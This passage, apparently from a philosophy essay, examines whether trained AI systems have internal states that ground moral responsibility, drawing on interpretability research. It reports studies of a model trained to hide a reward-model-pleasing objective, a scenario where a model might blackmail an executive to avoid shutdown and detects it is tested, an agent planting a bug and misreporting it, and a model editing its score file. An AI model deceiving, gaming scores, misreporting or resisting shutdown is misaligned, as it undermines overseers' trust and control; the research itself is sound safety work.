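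A developer could do something similar by running 10,000 copies of the knowing assistant with the same log and message, and with no randomness in word choice. All of them would tell the same lie. But someone who blamed the first copy could reply that the others are equally to blame, since they lied for the same reason. Todd considers this reply in the case of Barry. He answers that the traveller's resentment is undermined because she realises that the way Jane made the universes meant they had to turn out the same, not because there are so many copies.

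Todd also describes a version in which Jane can't predict what the people will do, and domes that begin in the same way turn out differently. He thinks we could then blame people for starting a war, because their counterparts in another dome avoided one. Nobody can predict exactly how training will turn out either, but Todd's case doesn't show that this alone would make trained systems more responsible than designed ones, because in his case the outcome is also not determined.

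Training can determine how a model turns out without anyone having planned the result. If engineers start with the same weights, use the same data in the same order, and make every calculation exactly repeatable, they will get the same model each time, but they may not know in advance what it will be like. We can imagine a third version of Todd's story in which Jane makes 10,000 identical deterministic universes without any idea of what will happen in them, and Barry lies in every one. Barry could still offer the excuse that he couldn't have turned out differently, but not that somebody planned his lie.

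Some critics of Mele's argument think planning matters. Todd mentions Waller's objection that Ernie differs from an ordinary agent in a deterministic universe because he does just what Diana intended. Todd doesn't think this makes a difference. Suppose we scold Barry, believing nobody designed his universe, and then learn that somebody did. It would be strange to apologise to him at once. Similarly, suppose Diana had sneezed and created the same zygote by accident. Ernie would have had the same life and the same reasons for what he did. It is hard to believe that the sneeze would make him responsible if he otherwise wouldn't be.

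Diana's foresight therefore seems relevant to how we should judge her, but not to how we should judge Ernie. This is good evidence against one reason for treating designed and trained systems differently, but it doesn't establish internal supervenience. Todd says that responsibility doesn't depend on anything outside the causal processes that make up an agent's *whole life*, and a historicist could agree. It is unclear whether training is part of a model's life, like childhood, or comes before it, like Diana's work on the zygote. If training is part of a model's life, the trained assistant and the one with typed-in weights have had different lives, and under Todd's principle they could differ in responsibility.

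### The responsibility gap

In "The Responsibility Gap" (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a learning machine does. We normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible because they can predict and control its behaviour. But if a machine learns from experience, its behaviour may depend on rules that nobody wrote and nobody can predict. Matthias thought it would then be unfair to blame the manufacturer or operator, and he didn't think we could blame the machine. He concluded that we must either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility.

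One reply, suggested by Johnson's discussion of the worm program, is that people who make or use a program without knowing precisely what it will do are taking a risk, and they can be responsible for taking it even if they can't predict the particular harm. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its individual moves but had good reason to expect that those moves would tend to win. Similarly, a company may be able to find out how often its assistant deceives customers even if it can't predict a particular false reply. If the company learns in testing that the assistant does so frequently and releases it anyway, it knows nearly as much as the engineer who typed in the weights.

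Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens propose filling the gap by agreement: someone of high rank could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. This would give victims someone to hold to account, but it is less clear that a person can make herself *blameworthy* by volunteering. If a parent agrees to pay for anything her son breaks and he breaks a window, she is liable for it but hasn't done anything wrong.

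These replies show that somebody will often be responsible for something, such as careless testing, but not that anybody is to blame for the lie itself. If the first refund company took every reasonable precaution, it may still owe the customer her money, but nobody there deceived her. If the assistant is to blame, this has to be because of what it is like, not because nobody else is to blame, since sometimes nobody is. When lightning burns down a house, the owner's wish to hold someone responsible isn't evidence that anyone is.

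What developers can foresee also changes over time. A company that fine-tuned a model on flawed code in 2023 could hardly have expected it to recommend enslaving people, whereas a company that did the same today without checking the result would be careless. If the two companies ended up with identical models, the second company would be more to blame. But the models would be equally disposed to harm people, and it is hard to see why the later one would be worse because its makers could have read about the danger.

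## Which functional states a trained network has

The third premise is that a trained AI system can be in functional states of the relevant kind, such as the knowing assistant's record of the unsent refund and its aim of closing the ticket. The programmer of the three-line refund program decided which contents of the computer's memory would count as "refund unsent", but no one decides this for a trained network. As List puts it, a neural network "does not by itself come with a symbolic interpretation".

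People can write a key for a network after it has been trained. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), C. Lee Giles and colleagues did this in 1992 with a network that read its input one symbol at a time. They grouped its internal activations into a few states and described the network as a finite-state automaton, a machine completely defined by a table like the refund program's. But if several different keys fit a network equally well, it is unclear which states the network really has.

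### Two networks for exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is a function of two inputs, *x* and *y*, each of which is 0 or 1. Its value is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Here are two small networks that compute it, each with two hidden units between the inputs and the output:

- **Network A:** *a* is 1 if at least one input is 1, and otherwise 0. *b* is 1 if the inputs are not both 1, and otherwise 0. The output is *a* + *b* − 1.
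- **Network B:** *s* is the sum *x* + *y*, and *r* is max(0, *x* + *y* − 1). The output is *s* − 2*r*.

| *x* | *y* | *a* | *b* | Output of A | *s* | *r* | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The networks are functionally alike if we look only at inputs and outputs. They are also alike if we treat all the hidden units as a single group. In each network, the group has three possible states, for inputs with no 1s, one 1 and two 1s, and these states have the same causes and effects in both networks.

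The networks differ in their individual units. No unit in B stands for "at least one". The networks also respond differently when we change a hidden unit's value. Suppose we give each network the inputs 0 and 1, but set its second hidden unit to the value it has when both inputs are 1. Network A then outputs 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Network B outputs 1 − 2 = −1, a value that neither network produces for any ordinary input.

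But if we also count combinations of units as states, network B does have a state for "at least one", though it takes both units to express it, because *a* = *s* − *r* in every row of the table. Similarly, *b* = 1 − *r* in every row, so we can change "not both" in B without changing "at least one" by raising *s* and *r* by 1 together. If we do this when the inputs are 0 and 1, the output is 2 − 2 = 0, as in A.

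So whether A and B have the same functional states depends on how detailed the description is and which combinations of units we allow. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same point about interpretations of networks. Each interpretation depends on a chosen level of abstraction, so a network always has more than one. At one extreme, the interpretation is the network itself, which is perfectly accurate but doesn't help us understand it.

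The moral argument requires describing functional states at an intermediate level of detail. If two agents had to match in every activation to share a functional state, no clerk could share one with a language model. But if we compared only what they say, we couldn't distinguish the knowing assistant from Block's machine, which looks up every reply in a gigantic list. A description in terms of records and aims is at that intermediate level, but we still need a reason to think it describes the network and isn't one we could apply to anything.

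### Putnam's rock

In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that we can read functional descriptions into anything. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the argument and replies to it. For example, we can match a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 to an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because its surroundings are always affecting it slightly. We can therefore define A as "whatever state the rock is in during the first, third, fifth or seventh minute" and B as "whatever state it is in during the second, fourth or sixth". Under these definitions, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as the automaton does. The same method works for any automaton without inputs, so if running the right automaton were enough to have a mind, the rock would have one.

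Chalmers replies that the rock only happens to go through this sequence. A system implements an automaton only if it would go from state A to state B however it got into A. It must also have the right transitions for states and inputs that never occur. A rock is not a calculator because it does not respond to different inputs as a calculator does.

This rules out the rock, but not every unwelcome case. Chalmers shows that if a system keeps a record of all its inputs and has a part, such as a dial, that stays wherever it is set, it implements *every* automaton with the same inputs and outputs. His example is a machine that outputs zero whatever number it receives. With an input record and a dial, it also implements an automaton that checks whether each number is prime and outputs zero in either case.

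Language models usually have an input record, because the context contains the conversation so far. Suppose a simple assistant always reads the log and tells customers the truth. If it also has something that works as a dial, then on this definition it implements an automaton that works out before each reply whether a lie would be profitable and tells the truth regardless, which is absurd. Most of us would trust an assistant that made this calculation differently from one that didn't. If we couldn't tell them apart by their functional states, we would learn nothing from evaluating those states that we couldn't learn from behaviour.

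Chalmers's solution is to require that the automaton's state have several parts that can vary independently. In his main version, each part must also correspond to a separate region of the physical system. The record of past inputs is a single list, so it can't stand in for the many interacting parts of a calculation. The requirement is a good answer to Putnam, but it may be too strict for neural networks. Network B has no separate region for "at least one", because that state involves both of its units.

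Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, objects that the reply to Putnam relies on what a system would have done. He argues for the weaker claim that, over a limited time, any open system goes through the same series of states as a given program running on a given input. His objection is strongest for consciousness, because it is hard to see how my present experience could depend on an unused part of my brain. It is weaker for intentions, because what someone intends seems to include what she would do if things were different. We distinguished the knowing assistant from the mistaken one partly in this way, by how each would reply if its log changed. Shagrir adds that even on Chalmers's account, a single system may implement several automata at once, and a functionalist would then have to say which of them matters to the system's mind.

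### Any algorithm in any network

Researchers face a practical version of Putnam's problem when they suspect that a network solves a task by a certain algorithm and want to know whether the algorithm's steps correspond to anything in the network. A common test is to run the network on two inputs, copy part of its internal state from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as it would if the network were using that algorithm. Researchers decide what to copy using an alignment map, a key that rewrites the network's activations so that particular parts of the result stand for particular steps of the algorithm. The equations *a* = *s* − *r* and *b* = 1 − *r* are a very simple alignment map.

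Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the key may be arbitrarily complicated, then under five assumptions any algorithm for a task passes the test on any network that performs the task. Passing therefore doesn't show which algorithm the network uses. One assumption is that different inputs always lead to different internal states. The internal state then preserves all the information about the input, much like Chalmers's input record, so a complicated enough key can compute what the algorithm would do next and select an internal state that produces that result.

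Their experiments show that such keys can be found in practice. In one task, the network saw two pairs of items and had to answer yes if both pairs matched or neither did, and no if only one did. The trained network was over 99% accurate. But with the most complicated keys, the algorithm also correctly predicted the results of more than 80% of the copying tests in an untrained network with random weights.

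In another task, the language model has to complete a sentence in which two people find something and one gives it to the other, by supplying the recipient's name. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million weights, and only those with 160 million or more learned to do this. The proposed algorithm chooses between the names by the order in which they appear. With a complicated key, it fitted untrained models of every size perfectly. The largest model began to master the task at about training step 3,000, but the algorithm fitted it almost perfectly before training started.

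In these cases the fit comes from the key, which is like a spy's codebook that can turn any text into the message the spy hoped for. Linear keys, which add up activations in fixed proportions, were more discriminating. They fit the largest Pythia model well only near the end of training, and their fit roughly followed the model's performance. The complicated keys also failed on names that had not appeared in the examples used to find them.

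This suggests that, to avoid reading a record of the refund into an assistant that doesn't have one, we should require the key to be simple and to work for new customers, new amounts and new wordings. Neither requirement is a complete solution. Sutter and colleagues say there is no principled way to decide how complex a key may be, and even their linear keys sometimes did better than the network itself, which suggests that these keys had learned part of the task too. But we can still reject a key that is far too complex, just as we can reject a scientific theory that makes a special exception for each observation without having a precise rule for how complicated a theory may be.

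### Many explanations of one network

Even strict tests can leave many rival explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive-or. The network was small enough for them to check almost every possible explanation.

The researchers first looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that can still compute exclusive-or when everything else is removed, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then tried to interpret the units in each circuit as logical operations such as "and" and "or", and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in all. They also started with two algorithms for exclusive-or and searched for places in the network where the copying test supported them. Both algorithms passed the test perfectly, and together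 they matched the network in 159 different ways.

As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. In a larger network that told handwritten noughts from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Choosing the simplest explanation did not reliably single one out, because several could be equally simple.

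These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may be different. One of their results gives some reason to expect a difference. When they trained a network to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. Perhaps a network that computes more functions has less room to compute each one in many ways. A language model computes a great many functions, but it also has vastly more units, which could give it more room.

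Some of the rival explanations may not conflict. A network may compute the same thing in several places, and if any one of them would be enough to produce the result, we don't have to decide which one is the explanation. Other rivals may differ only as much as networks A and B do.

The moral argument also doesn't need a unique explanation of everything in the network. Suppose that one explanation of the assistant's reply includes a record of the unsent refund, while another includes only a habit of reassuring annoyed customers. These explanations make different predictions, which we can test. On the first, the record should play a part in the reply, and changing it may change what the assistant says next. On the second, the contents of the log make no difference. If two explanations made the same predictions for every possible test of this kind, it would be hard to believe that the assistant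 was a liar on one and honest on the other. The main danger is that people stop testing when they find an explanation that fits.

### The same picture from different networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that can each draw only one picture. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and its distance from the centre, and outputs the colour at that point. The whole picture therefore shows how the network responds to every input, which would be impossible to show for a language model.

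On the website Picbreeder, people "bred" pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, without any fixed goal. Kumar and colleagues took a Picbreeder network that draws a skull and converted it into a network with ordinary layers. They then trained a second network, with the same layout but random starting weights, to copy the skull, and the two networks' pictures look identical.

The researchers then looked at what each hidden unit contributed. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared early and lasted through the later layers, and different units affected the mouth, the eyes and the overall shape. Changing one weight might widen the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, nothing was symmetrical until the final layer, and changing a weight distorted the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues call this organisation "fractured", because the network handles one thing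 in several unconnected places, and "entangled", because it mixes up things that ought to be separate. They compare it to badly written software, with the same instructions copied into many files.

The researchers tested whether the trained network would look more orderly, as network B does, if they described its activations in other combinations, but it did not. They found the same contrast in two other pictures. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes one of these, a butterfly, for which the trained network has internal patterns that ignore the symmetry of the wings. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses such pairs of networks to study how a network's internal organisation affects what happens when it continues learning.

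A network that draws a skull is very different from a language model, but Kumar and colleagues also give an example from GPT-3, a 2020 model. In three trials of each sum, it always added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers correctly, but always gave 10 as the total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. This suggests that it had no single way of adding. Newer models make fewer mistakes like this, but the skull network shows that a network can behave perfectly and still be disorganised inside.

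Suppose two assistants differ in the way the two skulls do, and both tell every customer the truth. The first has a single disposition to report what the record shows, which produces all its replies. The second has hundreds of unconnected habits, such as one for refunds in dollars and another for refunds in euros, which happen to cover every case. An interpretationist would say that both want to be honest. Someone who agrees with Aristotle that virtue requires a firm character might credit only the first with honesty, because a little more training could make the second dishonest about euros without changing its other habits. If that is right, credit for a virtue depends on how the behaviour is produced as well as on the behaviour itself.

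Other evidence suggests that trained networks become more alike. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues gave captions to language models and the matching photographs to vision models. For each item, they checked which other items each model represented most like it. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its groupings agreed with those of the vision models. But the highest score was only about 0.16, where 1 is complete agreement. Huh and colleagues suggest that networks converge because few ways of representing the world are good enough for many tasks at once. This fits what Méloux and colleagues found when they added tasks.

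This result is consistent with the skulls because it compares networks more coarsely. Networks A and B have different units, but they also group their inputs alike, since each responds the same way to (0, 1) and (1, 0). Such convergence would make it more likely that very different systems can share a state such as a record of a payment. It is weaker evidence that they share aims, because how a system groups pictures and captions doesn't show what it would do with them.

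### Whether beliefs can be separated

In 1990, William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that some neural networks have nothing inside them that could be a belief. We normally think of beliefs as separate states, so one can cause an action without the others contributing to it. For example, someone may have reason to go to her office both to send an email and to see her assistant, but go only because of the email.

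Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit to judge whether 16 sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", were true. The network succeeded, but no part of it stored any particular sentence, because every weight helped to store many of them. They concluded that it made no sense to ask which stored sentence was responsible for a given answer. They argued that if people's minds work the same way, people don't have beliefs as we ordinarily understand them.

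This would be a serious problem for judgments of moral worth. Suppose an assistant tells a customer the truth when she needs to know it and when telling her will also close the ticket. Whether the assistant deserves credit seems to depend on which of these considerations led it to tell her. If Ramsey, Stich and Garon are right about networks, there may be no fact about which one did.

In network B, however, states are separable without having units of their own. No unit stands for "at least one" or "not both", and *r* contributes to both, but we can still change one without changing the other. Much of the later research on interpreting networks looks for beliefs and concepts in this way. It assumes that a network represents a concept by a direction, a fixed combination of many activations, and that a single unit may take part in many directions. Sutter and colleagues describe a large body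 of work that relies on this assumption, but also cite strong evidence that networks represent some concepts in more complicated ways.

After finding a direction, we still have to show that it helps cause the reply, since information about the refund could be present in the network without affecting what it says. If the assistant is fractured like the skull, it might also have several records of the same refund, each affecting different replies. The 1990 argument was about knowledge stored in a network's weights, but the knowing assistant's record comes from one line in its context, which we can edit without retraining anything. By changing only that line, we can at least check whether the record makes a difference.

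### Weights, conversations and characters

The company may be running one set of weights in thousands of conversations at once, so it is not obvious what "the assistant" refers to, although we have written so far as if it were.

The weights alone can't determine whether the assistant lied. The two copies of one model discussed earlier have the same weights, W, but the log entry is "unsent" in the first copy's context, *c*₁, and "sent" in the second's, *c*₂. The model is therefore in a different functional state when it runs on W and *c*₁ than when it runs on W and *c*₂, and only the first copy lies.

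Identifying the assistant with a particular computer is no better. A company may send a customer's first message to one machine and her second to another. Each machine may also be serving many other customers, some of whom are hearing the truth. According to the Simons Foundation's abstract of Chalmers's talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, we talk to a virtual entity that belongs to the thread of a conversation and its memory, not to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. Chalmers calls this entity a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour makes sense on the assumption that it has the belief, whether or not it really does.

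The thread seems the best candidate for evaluating a particular lie, because it includes both the record and the disposition to misreport it. If the customer asks again tomorrow and a different machine answers, the record is still in the context, and the new reply can continue the same deception. Another customer's thread contains no trace of it. Lehigh University's version of the abstract for *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* mentions parallels with the television series *Severance*, in which office workers can't remember their home lives while at work, or their work while at home. It would be strange to demand that someone at home explain a lie she told at the office if she can't remember telling it and doesn't know why she did.

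*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) criticizes Chalmers for concentrating on the mechanics of conversations and leaving out whether there is any experience behind them. This omission matters if we want to know whether a thread can suffer, but less if we only want to know which states led to a false reply, unless intentions require consciousness.

The agent may also be the character that the model plays. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) proposes thinking of a chatbot as playing a part, so that we can use words like "knows" and "thinks" without crediting the model with human characteristics. A single thread can contain several characters. If a user asks for a scene in which an honest clerk argues with a dishonest one, the model writes both parts, and it would be a mistake to accuse the thread of lying because one of the clerks lies.

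Playing the part of a dishonest clerk hardly seems to excuse the knowing assistant. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, think it is unclear whether a model that follows an instruction to play a deceptive character has any real intention to deceive. The instructions might even change what the model takes to be true, in which case it would not be contradicting its own record. But the customer, unlike a theatre audience, doesn't know that the answers are part of an act, and an actor who gave false answers to real customers in a shop could hardly defend himself by saying that he was in character.

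The comparison with an actor isn't perfect, since the actor has beliefs and aims apart from the role, and perhaps the model has none. If it has none, there is no honest performer behind the dishonest character, and the states that produce the lie are the only ones we could evaluate. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) cautions against attributing beliefs to simple chatbots, but predicts that the gap between playing a role and really having beliefs and goals will narrow as developers give such systems more abilities.

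*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that characters emerge from the interaction between a model and its user, much as players create characters together in a game of Dungeons & Dragons. It presents this as an alternative to Jonathan Birch's assumption that any minds characters have are internal to the model. If a character's intentions depend partly on the user, they don't supervene on the system's internal states, and the argument's second premise is false of those intentions.

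This is plausible for a long shared story, in which the user decides half of what happens. It is less plausible for the refund, because the customer affects the assistant's reply only through the words she types, which are already in the context. If two customers typed the same question, one believing she was talking to a person and the other to a machine, the assistant would deceive both for the same reason.

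The context also includes the instructions that set up a character. Suppose the company's prompt tells the assistant to do whatever it takes to close tickets, and the assistant becomes truthful when an engineer deletes that sentence. In the conversation where it lied, the assistant still had the internal states of one that knew the truth. But the same weights could just as easily have produced an honest assistant, and whoever wrote the sentence is partly answerable for the lie.

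## What experiments show about the states behind a system's actions

The argument's first two premises are about what moral verdicts depend on. They could be true even if nobody could read any network's internal states, just as people can have motives that nobody else ever learns. Experiments bear mainly on the third premise, that a trained system can have states of the relevant kind, and on whether we could apply these verdicts in practice.

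### Raising the cost of helping

A man volunteers at a charity where someone he hopes to impress also works. We could ask him why he does it, but he might lie or not know. We would learn more by moving the other person to a different shift and seeing whether the man still turns up. Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, adapt this idea to AI systems. They expect an agent that helps for a moral reason to be less put off than one that helps for some other reason when helping requires greater sacrifice. Psychologists measure animals' motivation in a similar way, by making them work harder and harder for a reward until they give up.

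Persistence alone does not show that one agent behaves more morally than another, because some people stubbornly carry on with whatever they are doing. Mao and colleagues therefore set two conditions for that judgement. The more moral agent must be less sensitive to cost when the behaviour matters morally, and it must still adjust to cost when the behaviour is morally neutral. Neither condition depends on whether the agent learned its behaviour or a programmer built it in.

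The researchers tried the method on pairs of simulated agents trained by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they lead to reward. A tall agent can pick fruit from trees and shrubs and digest all of it. A short agent can reach only the shrubs, fails in 70% of its attempts to grasp fruit, and can digest only the yellow kind. The tall agent can't see colours, so it has to work out from the short agent's behaviour which fruit its partner needs. The tall agent counts as helping if the short agent tries and fails to take a yellow fruit, the tall agent picks and drops that fruit, and the short agent eats it. The researchers gradually widened a desert between the yellow fruit and the red, so that helping would take up more of the tall agent's time, because it can't eat while crossing.

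The tall agent's reward in training was

r′ = r − β · max(R_tall − R_short, 0),

where r is the reward for its own fruit and each R is a running total that gives more weight to recent fruit. The agent therefore loses reward whenever it gets ahead of its partner. If its total is 10 and its partner's is 4, the penalty is 4.5 when β is 0.75, but only 1.5 when β is 0.25. The researchers trained three tall agents, A, B and C, with β set to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. They then fixed the weights and tested the agents on deserts of various widths, some wider than any in training. As the desert grew, A consistently helped more than B, and C stopped helping altogether.

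Mao and colleagues draw no conclusion about the agents' moral cognition, because they did not run the comparison with a morally neutral behaviour. Without it, they cannot rule out that Agent A is just inflexible. They think if the short agent were removed, the tall agents would probably not understand the difference and would go on as before.

Even a successful comparison would leave it unclear whether the tall agent wants its partner to eat or dislikes being ahead. The penalty depends on the gap between the two totals, so the tall agent can also reduce it by eating less. Either motive might lead it to cross the desert with a yellow fruit in view. We could try to separate the motives by letting the tall agent throw away its own fruit, which would close the gap without helping anyone.

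It is harder to say what would count as a loss for a language model. A long detour is a loss for the tall agent under its reward formula, but a chatbot doesn't obviously lose anything by writing a longer reply. We could make honest replies keep the ticket open, but this would be a loss for the assistant only if it aims to close tickets, which is part of what we are trying to find out. The result would also matter more on Fearnley's counterfactual view of moral worth than on Markovits's, on which the dog-lover deserves credit for his rescue.

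### Unfamiliar moral problems

Newer tests of language models vary the moral problem. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Daniel Kilov and colleagues scored models and people on several abilities, including picking out the morally relevant features of a situation, weighing them, and noticing when important information is missing. On standard ethical vignettes, the models generally did better than people with no expertise in ethics. But several models did significantly worse than people on new scenarios that mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details. Someone writing a standard vignette removes nearly everything that doesn't matter, and so does some of the moral reasoning in advance.

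Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), distinguish between giving acceptable moral answers and giving them for the reasons that make them acceptable. They call the difficulty of telling these apart the facsimile problem. One way to approach it is to test a model on cases that are unlikely to have been in its training data and that resemble more familiar cases only on the surface. Suppose a man donates sperm so that his infertile son can have a child. A model that responds to the surface resemblance might wrongly object that this is incest.

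Such tests come closer than cost insensitivity to what Markovits's account of moral worth requires, since they check which reasons a system responds to. But most of them test the system's judgments, and a system can judge correctly that an action is wrong and still do it. The knowing assistant might explain why a company shouldn't lie about refunds, and then lie about one. We would have to compare its answers with what it does when handling support tickets.

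### An audit for a hidden objective

Training often relies on a reward model, a program that scores the trained model's replies. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to believe that reward models have certain fixed biases, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate, and to satisfy those biases while concealing that it was doing so. Four teams who did not know about this objective then investigated the model. Three of them found the objective, using methods that included studying the model's activations, questioning the model and searching its training data. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not find it.

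The model also exploited some biases it had learned about from documents but had never been rewarded for satisfying. This is the best reason to describe it as having an objective. Separate habits would have covered only the biases that training rewarded, whereas on Bratman's account someone who intends an end looks for new ways to achieve it.

Still, the researchers had planted the objective and could check the teams' answers against it. If a model acquired its aims by accident, nobody would have correct answers to check against, and the aims might be less clearly defined. *AuditBench* (2026) extends this kind of test to a range of models with hidden behaviours, also planted by researchers.

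It might be easier to ask the model. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes a technique that trains a model to report its own objectives, which doesn't require access to its activations or training data. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code, like those discussed earlier, can sometimes report that their code is insecure, which is some reason to expect the technique to work. But a model could also learn to confess the way it learns any other reply. A confession is good evidence only if it depends on the model's objective, so that a model with a different objective would give a different report. We therefore need to know which internal states a model's reports depend on.

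### Words a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for states of this kind in Anthropic's Claude models, mostly Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, they found a direction in its activations that tends to make the model say that word, immediately or later.

They did this by measuring how a small change in the activations at one layer affects the activations at the last layer. Let h_ℓ,t be the activations at layer ℓ and position t in the text. The researchers averaged the effect over many positions in a thousand texts:

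J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], for all positions t′ from t onwards.

The average matters because a state might lead to a word in one text for reasons peculiar to that text. To read the activations h at layer ℓ, they compute

softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h)),

where W is the network's own table for turning final activations into word scores, "norm" rescales the numbers, and softmax is the conversion of scores into probabilities used in sampling. The result is a ranked list of words. If the model has read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list at some of the middle layers contains "spider", though the word is neither in the question nor in the answer, "8".

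To test whether a list like this affects the answer or is only a by-product, the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction and left the rest of the activations unchanged. The model answered "6". Across 50 questions that required an unstated middle step, this kind of swap produced the answer that fitted the new word 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

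Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match China. This resembles the flexibility that Nye and Yoldas require of real beliefs, because one state combines with different questions to produce different answers. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such replacements worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the change.

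Many of the model's abilities don't depend on these states. When "Spanish" was exchanged for "French" in its internal states, the model identified a Spanish passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. So the model can use the same information in two ways, only one of which depends on the state it reports.

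Gurnee and colleagues compare these states to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think makes information available throughout the brain. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) interpret the results as clear signs of a hidden space for deliberation. Dehaene and Naccache helped originate the neuronal version of global workspace theory. They and their colleagues also note that people often invent explanations of their own behaviour, and that earlier research found that language models' explanations of how they add numbers similarly have little to do with how they add them. Anthropic invited the commentary, which includes Neel Nanda's replication of some of the findings on a model with publicly available weights.

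### Removing the suspicion of a test

Gurnee and colleagues also used the method on a staged scenario in which an AI system can blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. As Sonnet 4.5 read the scenario's emails, words such as "leverage" and "threat" appeared in the lists, along with "fake" and "fictional". The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test.

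The researchers then removed the directions for 28 words and fragments such as "fictional", "scenario" and "simulation". Afterward, the model mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, or about 7%.

So changing the states changed what the model did. If the intervention worked as intended, it changed something like a belief and left the model's aims alone. A man who behaves well because he has spotted a security camera has the same character when the camera is hidden, and we learn something about him from what he does then. Similarly, the 13 attempts may reveal a readiness to blackmail that the model already had. But the model still refused in most of the altered runs, often on the ground that blackmail is wrong whatever situation it was in. The removed directions also included those for "fake", "sham" and "fals", which might help the model recognise dishonesty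 as well as tests. If so, removing them could have weakened a reason against blackmail as well as the suspicion that nothing was at stake.

Another experiment changed states that seem more closely connected with motives. The researchers interrupted Haiku 4.5 in the middle of thousands of tasks, asked it to reflect on what it ought to do, and trained it to answer with relevant principles from the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. They trained it only on these reflections, then tested it without interruptions. In one test, an AI agent had failed to find a software bug, planted one itself, and now had to write a progress report. The report scored 0 if it admitted this and 1 if it presented the bug as real. The average score fell from 0.25 before the training to 0.07 afterwards.

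After training, words such as "honestly", "ethical" and "truth" appeared more often in the model's lists while it was reading the task. When the researchers removed the directions for 176 such words, the trained model's score rose to 0.22, while the original model's stayed at 0.25. On a second test, where the model was instructed to mislead users, training reduced the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing 63 directions raised it to only 0.23 and also raised the original model's score to 0.48.

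The experiment gives some support to the claim that the trained model reported the planted bug *because* it was dishonest not to, since the honest reports largely disappeared along with the states related to honesty. It doesn't settle whether the model would deserve credit. States linked to "ethical" and "honestly" might play the role of the concept of duty that Kant requires. On Arpaly and Markovits's view, it might be better for the model to be moved by the fact that someone will rely on the report, but we can't determine from a list of single words whether it was.

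### What a list of words leaves out

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the research, describes a model that was asked to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file containing the score. As it typed the false values, the word "manipulation" appeared in its list. Anthropic says the method "reveals its intentions".

This may be right, but an intention is more than a set of concepts. A clerk who thinks "I must not fake the figures" and one who thinks "I'll fake the figures" both have the concept of faking in mind. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows which concepts are present but not how they are combined. In their examples, "fake" appears when a model is itself faking something, by inventing a software bug, but also when a model reads search results that someone else forged or a scenario that someone else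 staged.

The researchers also examined the model with the hidden objective. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 words at the start of its replies, even when the user only asked it to multiply 17 by 23. They never appeared in a similar model without the objective. This would be a useful warning to an auditor. However, the model with the objective had also been trained to hold many beliefs about reward models, so the words might reflect those beliefs and not its objective. The researchers did not report swapping these words to see whether the model stopped adding chocolate to recipes.

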